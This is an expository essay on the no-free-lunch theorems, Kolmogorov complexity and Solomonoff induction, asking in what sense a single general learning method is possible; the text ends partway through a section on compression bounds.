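# No-free-lunch theorems, Kolmogorov complexity and the possibility of a general learner

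## What a general learner would be

Machine learning is the study of procedures that use examples with known answers to produce answers for new cases. Some of these procedures have one use, such as reading handwriting, and others have many. Could a single method learn whatever there is to learn, or does each kind of problem need its own?

The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, show that all methods predict unseen cases equally well on average over all possible problems. Algorithmic information theory, which dates from the 1960s, measures how simple a thing is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. It also supplies an idealised method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, which favours simple explanations and does nearly as well as any method a computer could run. People disagree less about the mathematics than about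 what it means for a general learner, and some of the disagreement persists because they use that phrase for quite different things.

### A small problem

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A hidden rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. It maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The task is to work out what it maps 0 to.

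The natural answer is 0, since the rule "repeat the input" fits all three cases. Another rule fits them just as well: take the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19. At 4, 8 and 11 the product is 0, so the rule repeats the input, but at 0 it gives 9. The two rules disagree on all sixteen remaining numbers, because 19 is prime and cannot divide the product unless it divides one of the three factors. In all, about 288 quintillion rules (19 to the power of 16) fit the three cases.

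The true rule is the *target function*, which assigns the correct label to every input. The three known cases are the *training examples*. A *learner* is a procedure that takes the training examples and predicts the labels of the other inputs. Its *off-training-set error* is the share of those predictions that are wrong. If the target function returns its input unchanged and the learner chooses the cubic rule, the learner fits the training examples perfectly but has an off-training-set error of 100 per cent.

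Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, define the error this way for any finite sets of inputs and labels. Most learning theory also counts the inputs already seen. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, preferred to leave them out. That makes sense in a problem like this one, because a learner that merely stored its examples in a table would get those inputs right without learning anything about the rest.

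Nothing in the three examples favours repeating the input over the cubic rule. Whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit is its *inductive bias*. The obvious bias here is towards straight lines, and Ebtekar and colleagues explain why counting rules doesn't justify it. The counting argument is that this arithmetic has only 361 rules of the form ax + b, against 130,321 with powers up to x³, so a line that fits three examples looks less like a fluke. But the cubic rule also belongs to a family of 361, the rules that begin x³ − 4x² and differ only in their last two terms. That family looks tailored to the examples, but without a prior preference for lines the two cases are formally symmetrical. The bias towards lines also does very badly when the target function rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, a rule most people would call simple too.

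An inductive bias can be written as a *prior*, a set of weights on the possible rules before any data come in. A learner that follows Bayes' rule removes the rules that contradict the examples and rescales the weights of the rest. The *uniform prior* gives every possible target function the same weight. With this prior, the remaining rules split evenly among the nineteen possible answers for 0, so the learner can predict the answer for 0 no better than it could at the start.

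In practice a person often supplies the bias. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) points out that many standard methods take two inputs: the data, and a model, meaning a set of candidate rules (or a prior over them) that the user picks for the problem. One procedure can then serve in many fields with a different model each time. This makes it general only in a modest sense, since the user does much of the fitting of the method to the problem. The dispute over general learners mostly concerns procedures that take only the data, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call "data-only". Such a procedure has its bias built in before it is applied to a problem.

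### Four meanings of "general"

A learner might count as general because it is

- (a) best on every problem;
- (b) better than chance on every problem;
- (c) nearly as good as any computable predictor, up to a fixed cost;
- (d) good on the range of problems our world poses.

Later sections refer to these meanings by letter.

No learner can be general in sense (a), as the small problem shows. For any target function, there is a learner that ignores its examples and always outputs that function, so it makes no errors on that problem. A learner that was best on every problem would have to do as well as each of these learners on its own problem. But "repeat the input" and the cubic rule produce the same three training examples, and a learner that sees them has to give a single answer for 0, so it cannot match both rules. A weaker version of (a) would require only that the learner do well wherever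 some learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that in most standard set-ups no data-only learner manages that either.

Meaning (b) requires a learner to beat blind guessing, rather than other learners, whatever the target function is. With nineteen possible labels, blind guessing is right about once in nineteen tries. An opponent could defeat the learner by looking at its sixteen predictions and choosing a target function that agrees with the training examples but contradicts all sixteen. Like (a), (b) covers every logically possible problem, including those in which the labels of seen inputs have nothing to do with the labels of unseen ones.

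Meaning (c) concerns a different setting, in which a predictor sees a sequence one symbol at a time and gives probabilities for each symbol before seeing it. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) distinguishes two goals for such a predictor. A universally *reliable* predictor converges on the right probabilities whenever a computable process generates the sequence. A universally *optimal* predictor, which is what (c) describes, does about as well as any computable predictor on any sequence. Optimality requires the assumption that the methods people could use to predict nature are computable, but not that nature itself is. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Schervish's remark that, as far as he knew, statisticians' computational limits do not apply to nature. A learner of kind (c) is close to useless for predicting fair coin tosses, as is every other predictor.

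The learner's total loss may exceed a rival method's by an amount that depends on the rival but does not grow with the length of the sequence. This amount may be negligible when averaged over a million predictions, but it may dominate the total loss over three. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend Solomonoff induction, grant that it becomes large when the rival is a specialised method that exploits background knowledge.

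*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) connects (c) to problems like the one about 0 by writing them as sequences, with each input followed by its label. The small problem becomes the task of continuing 4, 4, 8, 8, 11, 11, 0. The translation is imperfect, because a sequence predictor is given the right answer after every guess, whereas a learner with a fixed set of training examples gets no further correction. Lattimore and Hutter note that, for sequences without randomness, there is a limit on the total number of errors Solomonoff induction makes, but the limit doesn't specify when they occur, so they could all fall on the cases one cares about.

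Meaning (d) depends on what the world is like, which no theorem settles. Rao and colleagues argued along these lines in 1995 in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* They accepted that gains and losses cancel over all target functions, but held that a sum that ignores how often each function occurs is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Wolpert did not dispute (d) itself. He wrote that he was not claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in practice, and that his concern was what one can prove without assumptions about the target. A learner could satisfy (d) without satisfying (a), (b) or (c).

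### From Hume to Solomonoff

Henderson (2022), in *The Problem of Induction*, traces the doubt behind the no-free-lunch theorems to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* of 1739, with a shorter version in his *Enquiry* of 1748. In Henderson's example, bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, and everyone expects the next such loaf to do the same. Hume considers what supports this kind of expectation in the *Enquiry* chapter *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. He begins by separating matters of fact from relations of ideas, such as the theorems of geometry, which thought alone can establish. Whether the next loaf will nourish is a matter of fact, and logic cannot support the expectation because the loaf could fail to nourish without contradiction. Experience seems to be the only other source of support. But arguing that such expectations will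 hold up because they have held up in the past assumes the very kind of inference in question.

Nelson Goodman added a difficulty in the 1950s. The past contains many patterns with conflicting continuations, such as "repeat the input" and the cubic rule. Even if someone could guarantee that past patterns continue, the guarantee would not determine which of them to follow.

Researchers on learning machines later turned these doubts into theorems. Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" (1969), an early related result, shows that any two objects are equally similar if every possible property counts the same. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) proved that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal degree of bad performance in others. Wolpert, who had published an early version in 1992 and credited the name "no free lunch" to the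 computer scientist David Haussler, applied the idea to cross-validation. This common way of choosing between learners holds back some of the training examples and picks the learner that makes the fewest errors on them. Anti-cross-validation picks the learner that makes the most. By Wolpert's count, anti-cross-validation wins in as many situations as cross-validation does.

The other line of thought is older than Watanabe's theorem. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed treating nearly all induction as the continuation of one very long string of symbols. In one of his four models for doing this, a string's prior weight depends on the length of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer able to run any program) print that string. Shorter inputs give the string more weight.

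Solomonoff claimed little for his method at first. He warned in the abstract that the paper contains few rigorous results, and according to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) he only speculated that the method was about as good as most others; he and Leonid Levin found the optimality results later. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, few people read the work until Andrei Kolmogorov, who had reached similar ideas independently, began to cite it in 1968. As Vitányi explains in *A General System for Machine Learning*, the eventual result was that a single universal prior can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, although no computer can calculate the universal prior itself.

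These two lines of work led to opposed conclusions. One is that there is no general learner. On this view, every learner has an inductive bias that helps it on some problems and hurts it on others, so anyone who wants a successful method must design it for a particular domain. Sterkenburg describes the core of this view, that no learning method is universal, as a basic lesson of machine learning.

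On the other view, a general learner is possible, at least in principle. It needs a bias, but a preference for short descriptions suits structured problems of every kind, so nobody has to specify the kind of structure in advance. Rathmanner and Hutter present Solomonoff induction as proof that general learning is possible, and Lattimore and Hutter hold that such a universal bias lets one algorithm succeed "in all interesting problem domains".

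## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Most of the theorems called "no free lunch" compare methods by their average performance over all possible problems. One version, common in textbooks, instead shows that for each learner there is a problem on which it fails. Another family concerns search, where the aim is to find the input with the best value. All of these theorems rest on the same short counting argument.

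### Counting the rules that fit

Ebtekar and colleagues state the basic result by counting functions. Suppose a problem has n possible inputs and k possible labels, and a learner has seen the correct labels of m inputs. A function that fits these examples must match the labels of the m seen inputs but can take any of the k labels at each of the other n − m, so exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them, whichever label is chosen. Each label therefore occurs equally often at that input among the functions that fit, and any prediction the learner makes there is right for one in k of them.

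We can list every case in a small problem. The inputs are the eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, and each has the label 0 or 1. Two learners have seen that 000, 001, 010 and 011 have the label 0 and that 100 has the label 1. Three inputs remain, so 2³ = 8 functions fit these labels. One learner concludes that the label equals the first bit and predicts 1 for the three unseen inputs. The other concludes that only 100 has the label 1 and predicts 0 for all three.

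| True labels of 101, 110 and 111 | Right answers from "copy the first bit" | Right answers from "1 only for 100" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other set of three predictions produces the same scores in a different order, so it also gets 1.5 of the three right on average. A learner that tosses a coin for each answer has the same average. The average does not depend on how a learner arrives at its predictions, so studying the five examples carefully does not raise it. Lattimore and Hutter give the general result that, under the uniform prior, every learner has an expected off-training-set error of (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of labels. That is 1/2 with two labels and 18/19 with nineteen.

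Getting feedback after each guess doesn't help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who guesses each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, and finds out at breakfast. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible strategies for basing each guess on the previous days. Each strategy is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history.

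### Schaffer's and Wolpert's theorems

Schaffer's 1994 conservation law and Wolpert's 1996 theorem extend this count to noisy problems, in which the same input can have different labels. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's restatement for two labels, each input has its own probability of being labeled 1, and the average gives equal weight to all ways of setting these probabilities between 0 and 1. The inputs may come from any distribution. The expected off-training-set error is exactly 1/2 for every learner and any number of examples smaller than the number of inputs.

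Rao and colleagues showed in 1995 that Schaffer's law amounts to the simple mathematical observation that if both possible labels of an unseen input are weighted equally, any guess about it has an average error of 1/2. The theorem is interesting because it covers so many learners, including some that nobody had thought of as making an assumption.

Wolpert's result also holds for each training set separately. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes it as

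E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

where d is the training set, A and B are any two learners, and Φ is the expected loss on inputs outside d. Under the uniform prior, then, there is no especially informative training set that would let a good learner pull ahead.

The equality depends on how errors are scored. Suppose a learner may answer with any number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the square of the distance from the true label. A learner that always answers 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 on every problem, while one that answers only 0 or 1 has an average loss of 1/2. Wolpert accepts that such free lunches exist when the loss function breaks the theorem's conditions. Here the advantage comes from giving a cautious answer, and the learner gets it without using the examples. If the loss is the distance instead of its square, both learners average 1/2.

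### Cross-validation and its opposite

Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, analysed numerical examples to show that the theorem also covers cross-validation, which many people had regarded as an exception because it seems to let the data choose the learner. Wolpert's general argument compares two scientists who have the same fixed list of favourite learners. One chooses from it by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation, and each then trains the chosen learner on all the data. Because the list is fixed, each scientist's whole procedure is a rule that turns a training set into predictions, so it is itself a learner and the theorem applies to it.

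Ebtekar and colleagues describe a statistician in such a world who draws random rules that fit the training examples and discards each one that fails a test on held-back data. Eventually a rule passes, but its predictions on all other inputs are no better than chance, because it is still a random rule there.

No one acts as if they lived in such a world. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, and notes that target functions on which it wins are difficult to construct. He infers that trust in cross-validation reflects a prior that nobody has managed to write down. He observes that people dispute a preference for smooth functions or short descriptions, but hardly anyone disputes using hidden test data to decide which learner is best.

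Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion that cross-validation has no more justification than its opposite. They consider a simplified form that trains M learners on half of n examples, drawn independently from one source, and keeps the learner that makes the fewest errors on the other half. For any target, the chosen learner's expected error exceeds that of the best learner by at most √(log M / n), which is about two percentage points with 100 learners and 10,000 examples. Anti-cross-validation, which keeps the learner that makes the most errors, has an expected error within the same distance of the worst learner's.

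These bounds are consistent with Wolpert's theorem because, under the uniform prior, the best and the worst learner on the list almost always have about the same error, close to 1/2. It therefore makes no difference that cross-validation finds the best one and anti-cross-validation the worst. The bounds also count errors on all inputs, while Wolpert's theorem leaves out the seen ones, but that difference alone does not reconcile the two results. If each input consists of 40 random bits and the learner has fewer than a million examples, the two ways of measuring the expected error differ by less than about one in a million.

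The two bounds also show that the methods can win by very different margins, even though they tie on average. When the two error measures nearly coincide, anti-cross-validation can beat cross-validation by at most about 2√(log M / n) on any target, or about four percentage points in the example, while cross-validation can win by almost 100. Cross-validation's large wins on a few targets offset its very small losses on a great many others. One method can therefore be much safer than another with the same average error. Wolpert speculates that such "head-to-head" differences, where one method sometimes wins by a margin the other never achieves, might eventually provide a rationale for cross-validation.

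Wolpert replies that bounds of this sort take the target function as given and average over the training sets it might produce, whereas a scientist has one training set and doesn't know the target. In the abstract of his 1996 paper, he denied that low error on a large training set, achieved with few candidate rules to choose from, makes low error outside that set probable.

A rule written down in advance has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of correctly predicting 100 labels that are coin tosses, so such a misleading success is extremely rare, whatever the target. Yet if it does happen under the uniform prior, the next label is still as likely to be 0 as 1, because under that prior every success is luck. Both claims are correct, but the second depends on a prior that rules out learning from any number of successes. Someone who initially gave the rule a one in a billion chance of being correct, and otherwise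 expected coin tosses, would favour the rule by odds of about 10²¹ to 1 after 100 correct predictions.

### A worst case for every learner

The textbook version avoids the argument over priors. It is Theorem 5.1 of *Understanding Machine Learning* by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, which appeared in 2014, and Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a machine-checked proof. The theorem concerns problems with two labels and more than 2m possible inputs. For any learner that receives m examples, there is a source of labelled inputs such that

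- some rule predicts this source without any error, and
- with probability at least 1/7, the learner receives examples from which it produces a rule with an error above 1/8.

The error here is the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh draw from the source, whether or not the learner has seen that input before.

The proof starts with any 2m inputs and all 2²ᵐ ways of labelling them. A labelling defines a source that draws each of the 2m inputs with equal probability and attaches its label. After m draws, the learner has seen at most m different inputs, so at least half of the 2m are unseen.

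For any unseen input, the labellings form pairs that differ only on that input. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training examples, so the learner makes the same prediction for both and is wrong for exactly one. Its error on unseen inputs, averaged over all labellings, is therefore 1/2. Unseen inputs make up at least half the total, so its average error over all inputs is at least 1/4, and for at least one labelling its error must be at least that high.

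The last step of the proof gives the theorem's constants. Because error lies between 0 and 1, if the learner's error exceeded 1/8 with probability below 1/7, its expected error would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4. This contradicts the previous step, which showed that the expected error is at least 1/4.

The average over labellings is used only to prove that a bad case exists, and the theorem does not establish how often such cases occur. A learner can also face worse than an error of 1/8 with a probability of 1/7. If there are ten times as many inputs as examples, some labelling gives the learner an expected error of at least 45 per cent, by the same argument.

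The theorem proves that for each learner and each number of examples, there is a source on which the learner does badly. The same learner might do well on that source with more examples, and another learner that already favours the right labelling makes no errors on it. The bad source can differ from learner to learner, so the theorem does not prove that there is a single source on which every learner does badly. It does follow that no data-only learner does well on every source where some other learner does. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take this to be the sound core of the no-free-lunch results.

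The lack of a best learner does not imply Wolpert's claim that all learners are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite theorems by the philosopher Gordon Belot about computable methods for predicting infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. For each method, another succeeds wherever the first does and in some other cases too. No method in that setting is best, but some are better than others.

### The version for search

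A search method tries to find an input with a high or low value, such as the shortest route through a set of cities. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider functions with finitely many inputs and finitely many possible values. The method evaluates the function at one input, then uses the result to decide where to look next, and never returns to an input it has already tried. Its score after m evaluations may depend in any way on the list of values it has found, for instance on the lowest one. In the notation of Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the theorem is

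Σ δ(s, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(s, c(Y(f, m, b)))

with both sums running over all functions f. Here a and b are any two search methods, Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that a finds on f in m evaluations, and c turns that list into a score. The symbol δ stands for 1 if the score equals s and for 0 otherwise, so each side simply counts the functions on which a method scores s. The theorem holds for every s, every m and every way of scoring.

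The count from the beginning of this section explains why. Suppose there are n inputs and k possible values, and we want to count the functions on which method a finds a particular list of m values. The method's starting point determines the input at which the function must take the first value. That value determines which input the method tries second, and so on. The list therefore fixes the function at m inputs and leaves it free at the other n − m, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions produce the list, whichever method is used.

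One consequence is that a method that always moves to the lowest neighbouring value is as good on average at finding high values as a method that always climbs, and no better at finding low ones. Blind search does as well as both. Igel and Toussaint also calculated that on functions with n inputs, r of them optimal, any method needs (n + 1)/(r + 1) evaluations on average to find an optimum, so finding a single best input among 1,000 takes 500.5. Wolpert and Macready concluded that a method's success on a few sample problems is little evidence that it will succeed on others.

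The theorem counts evaluations but not computing time, and it leaves out methods such as branch and bound, which rely on evaluating incomplete solutions. Many practical methods also revisit inputs, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that this breaks the symmetry the theorem depends on.

The no-free-lunch result does not carry over to functions of real numbers, except in what *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) describes as a few extreme cases, such as constant functions. This matters less in practice because digital computers work with finitely many numbers. Wolpert and Macready point out that functions on such machines automatically meet the conditions of their theorems.

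### Closure under permutation

A search method only has to work on some of the possible functions. Igel and Toussaint report that Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found in 2001 exactly when all search methods perform equally on a smaller set. If every function in the set is equally likely, this happens if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that whenever it contains a function, it also contains every function one can make by shuffling the values among the inputs. For example, the four functions on two-bit strings that have the value 1 at exactly one input and 0 at the others form such a set. If one adds the function that has the value 1 at 00 and 01 only, the set is no longer closed, because the functions with two 1s in other places are missing.

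The four-function set shows why the condition is needed. A searcher knows that exactly one input has the value 1, but the values it has already seen don't indicate which of the remaining inputs that is. As *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains, even if a searcher knows how many untested points have each value, every arrangement of those values is equally likely.

Igel and Toussaint then removed the requirement that all functions be equally likely. They sorted functions into classes whose members are shuffles of one another, and proved that all search methods perform equally if and only if the functions within each class are equally likely. Functions in different classes may have different probabilities.

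One direction follows from the earlier result, since each class is closed under permutation. For the other, suppose f and its shuffled version g have different probabilities. One method goes through the inputs in a fixed order, and a second uses the order that produces the same list of values on g as the first produces on f. If the score is 1 for exactly that list and 0 for any other, the first method scores 1 with the probability of f and the second with the probability of g, so their performances differ.

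The three-bit problem has 2⁸ = 256 functions. Shuffling preserves the number of 1s, which can be anything from 0 to 8, so there are nine classes. A set that is closed under permutation must contain all or none of each class, so there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 non-empty closed sets. In total, there are 2²⁵⁶ − 1 non-empty sets of functions, or about 10⁷⁷.

The condition applies to search and does not carry over to learning unchanged. Suppose that exactly one of the eight inputs has the label 1 and that the five seen inputs all have the label 0. No search algorithm is better than another at finding the 1. But a learner that predicts 0 for all three unseen inputs gets two right, while one that predicts 1 for all three gets only one right. Learners are equal only if every label remains equally probable at each unseen input, given the labels already seen.

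The uniform prior meets this requirement, and so do some others. Suppose the target must have an even number of 1s, which excludes half of the 256 functions. Once a learner has seen five labels, four functions remain, and each unseen input has the label 1 in two of them. Every learner still gets 1.5 of the three unseen labels right on average, though one that had seen seven labels could work out the eighth. The fact that some functions never occur therefore doesn't by itself show that one learner can do better than another.

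The figure of 511 in 10⁷⁷ is a count of sets, and it measures how probable a closed set is only if every set is equally probable. *Beyond No Free Lunch* reports that many researchers concluded from the rarity of closed sets that the theorems hardly matter in practice. But those who object to a uniform prior over functions have little basis for assuming one over sets of functions. Igel and Toussaint attach the condition "if F is chosen uniformly" to their own result, then consider what would follow if the closed sets were the relevant ones.

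An argument that goes back to Igel and Toussaint's *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* relies on the structure of practical problems. In most of them, some inputs are neighbours, and either neighbouring inputs don't have wildly different values or the function has fewer local minima than it could. Shuffling the values destroys these features, so a set of functions limited in either way is not closed under permutation.

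This argument is better than the count, but it establishes little about how much a good method can gain. On three-bit strings, where neighbours differ in one bit, a function can have at most four low points (inputs with a lower value than all their neighbours). Only two of the 256 functions have four. Without those two, the set is no longer closed, and search methods can differ in performance. Igel and Toussaint say that breaking the condition offers the possibility of a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch. In this example, if we total the functions on which each of two methods achieves a given score, the totals can differ by at most two out of 254.

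### Averaging over priors

The most common objection to all the results that average over problems, which Rao and colleagues made, is that the uniform prior suits only a uniformly random universe. They add that learning is impossible in such a universe by definition, so the finding that all learners perform equally there is not very informative.

Wolpert answers that he uses the uniform prior as a tool and doesn't recommend it as a belief. He also denies that a non-uniform prior is enough to justify a particular method, since the true prior may be non-uniform in a way that favours a different one. A method's expected score is the sum, over all functions, of each function's probability times the method's score on it, so a method does well to the extent that it scores highly on the more probable functions. He presumes that researchers' long effort to find short routes between cities has produced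 methods that suit the route problems people care about.

He then averages over all possible priors instead of over functions, and proves that any two search methods again perform equally. If one method does better than another for some set of priors, it must do correspondingly worse for the rest. For the three-bit problem, a prior is a list of 256 non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Averaging evenly over all such lists gives each function a probability of 1/256, because nothing in the average distinguishes one function from another. Since an expected score is a sum weighted by these probabilities, its average over all priors equals its value under the average prior, which is uniform.

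Almost every prior favours some search methods over others, but these advantages cancel when averaged over all priors. Wolpert had already drawn a similar conclusion for learning in 1996. In his account, the uniform prior is the average of all the others, so it is not an anomaly.

The step is mathematically sound, but it provides no new evidence. As the calculation shows, averaging evenly over priors gives the uniform prior again, and anyone who doubted that all functions are equally likely in the world can just as well doubt that all priors are. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make this objection and add another. Wolpert holds that the user of a learner must show that the true prior is one that suits the learner. They reply that he must also justify the even weighting and the assumption that a true prior exists. He appears to think of the true prior as a physical fact about how the universe generates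 learning problems, and they see little reason to believe in such a fact.

The theorems still show that support for a learner has to come from an assumption about which problems occur. Past success doesn't remove this need, since Ebtekar and colleagues obtain the same counting result for learning from earlier problems. The theorems are also compatible with a learner that favors short programs. Lattimore and Hutter show that such a learner has an advantage if the prior gives short programs more weight, and Wolpert replies that this simply assumes a particular prior, which his theorems allow.

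### Which general learners the theorems exclude

The theorems rule out meanings (a), best on every problem, and (b), better than chance on every problem. Both had already failed on the small problem about 0. The worst-case theorem also rules out the weaker version of (a) in the usual setting, where the number of examples is limited. The results on averages also show that a learner can do better than chance on some functions only if it does worse than chance on others.

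The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out meaning (c), predicting nearly as well as any computable predictor, because the fixed extra loss it allows depends on which predictor the learner is compared with. In the worst-case theorem, the learner is compared with a predictor that already contains the right labelling. For most labellings, a program that contains the labelling needs about as many bits as there are labels. A learner that gives each label a probability of 1/2 loses one bit per label, so its total loss is about as large as the extra loss that (c) allows. Meaning (c) is also consistent with all learners doing equally well on average, because it lets a learner do badly wherever every computable predictor does badly.

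The theorems don't rule out meaning (d) either, because it concerns only the problems that occur in our world. But they imply that any learner that beats chance on those problems must do worse than chance, on average, on all the others.

But a learner can do well on one function with only a tiny loss on the others. With twenty unseen inputs and two labels, any learner's predictions are entirely right for one of the 1,048,576 functions that fit the examples, and its average error on the rest is 50.00005 per cent. If that one function were always the true one, the learner would never make a mistake, and its extra error would fall only on problems that nobody meets. Lattimore and Hutter argue that nearly all the neglected problems are random, and no more interesting than predicting coin tosses. A defender of (d) still has to say what real-world problems have in common that a learner could favour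 in advance.

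## Kolmogorov complexity and the claim that real data are simple

One answer to the no-free-lunch theorems is that the problems people meet have short descriptions. Handwriting, house prices and protein shapes have no obvious feature in common, so this answer needs a measure of description length that covers every kind of structure, and the usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity. Problems with low Kolmogorov complexity are extremely rare among all possible problems, and whether the ones people meet are among them is an empirical question.

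### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal Turing machine. Lattimore and Hutter compare a string of a million 1s with a record of a million coin tosses. A program for the string of 1s needs a loop that prints 1s, plus the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. Printing two million 1s takes about one bit more. For the coin tosses, there is almost never a better program than one that contains the entire record, so twice as many tosses need a program twice as long. No string has a complexity much above its own length, because a program can always consist of a print instruction followed by the string.

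These lengths depend on the choice of machine, but for any two machines they differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string.

Analyzing learning also requires *conditional* complexity, K(y|x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as input. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the label of each input is its last bit. If the inputs X are random, the list of labels Y looks like a series of coin tosses, and no short program can print it without X. A program given X only has to copy the last bit of each input. So K(Y) is large, but K(Y|X), the quantity that matters for predicting labels, is tiny.

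### Why most problems are incompressible

A string is *incompressible* if it has no description much shorter than itself. Almost all strings are incompressible, which we can prove by counting programs. Programs are strings of bits, and there are 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most m bits. Each program outputs at most one string. So of the 2ⁿ strings with n bits, at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 have a program at least k bits shorter than the string. These make up a fraction of less than 2¹⁻ᵏ of all n-bit strings.

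For k = 20 the fraction is 2⁻¹⁹, or about 2 in a million, regardless of the strings' length. A file of a billion random bits is as unlikely to shrink by 20 bits as a file of a thousand.

A target function can also be written as a string by listing the labels of all its inputs in a fixed order. With 1,000 inputs and two labels, the string has 1,000 bits. The chance that a function drawn from the uniform prior has a description of 980 bits or fewer is therefore below 2 in a million. For 500 bits or fewer, the chance is below one in 10¹⁵⁰.

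*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) bases its reply to the no-free-lunch theorems on the claim that real data are simple. A problem drawn from the uniform prior almost always lacks structure, even though the prior sounds neutral.

### Bounding K without computing it

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose one existed and was 10,000 bits long. With a few extra lines, it could go through all strings in order of length and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The count above shows that such a string exists. But the extended program is far shorter than a million bits and outputs the string, so the string's complexity can't exceed a million bits, which is a contradiction. A longer original program would lead to the same contradiction with a larger threshold, because writing a larger number takes only a few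 more bits.

One can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs shorter than x in parallel, one step at a time, and recording the length of the shortest that has printed x and halted. This length can only decrease, and it eventually reaches K(x). But nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might still print x. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) calls such a quantity "upper semicomputable".

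In practice, people estimate K with an ordinary compression program. The compressed file and the program that unpacks it together describe the data, so their combined size is an upper bound on K. Failing to compress the data does not prove that K is large. A standard compressor cannot shrink the first million binary digits of π, for example, yet a short program prints them. Goldblum and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's result that large complexity is impossible to verify, so measurements can show that a dataset is simple but never that it is complex.

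### A no-free-lunch theorem about compression

Goldblum and colleagues also use the counting argument to prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. It concerns classifiers that give a probability to each possible label. A classifier's *cross-entropy* on a dataset is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, so lower is better and a perfect classifier scores 0. Suppose a dataset has n examples, with labels drawn uniformly at random from C classes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

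CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

The first term, ln C, is the score for giving every label the probability 1/C, which amounts to blind guessing. The large bracket is the most, in bits, that a classifier can save over the whole dataset compared with guessing. Multiplying by ln 2 converts bits into *nats*, the units of the natural logarithm, and dividing by n gives the saving per example. Within the bracket,

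- K(p) is the length of the shortest description of the classifier;
- 2 log₂ K(p) is the cost of marking where that description ends;
- log₂(1/δ) allows for the small chance that the random labels happen to be compressible;
- c is a constant that depends on the programming language.

The proof uses the classifier to compress the labels. Arithmetic coding gives short codes to labels to which the classifier assigns high probability. The total code length is at most two bits more than the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities assigned to the true labels. Anyone who has the inputs, the classifier and this code can recover the labels, so the classifier and the code together cannot be shorter than K(Y|X), apart from small overheads. For random labels, K(Y|X) is almost certainly close to its maximum of n log₂ C bits. If the classifier is short, nearly all of those bits must be in the code, and the code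 is that long only if the cross-entropy is close to ln C.

On 50,000 examples with random labels from ten classes, guessing gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. For a classifier with a description of 10,000 bits and a δ of one in a million, the bracketed term in the bound is about 10,050 bits without the constant. This lowers the bound by 0.14, to 2.16 nats. A classifier could reach about this loss by storing 3,000 of the labels in a table and guessing the rest.

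For a classifier with a description of a million bits, the formula gives about −11.6. Cross-entropy is never negative, so this bound rules nothing out. All 50,000 labels fit into about 166,000 bits, so a classifier of this size could have memorised them. Many neural networks have millions of parameters and are well into the range where this happens. Goldblum and colleagues mention an experiment in which a network learned to fit images with random labels, which their theorem allows.

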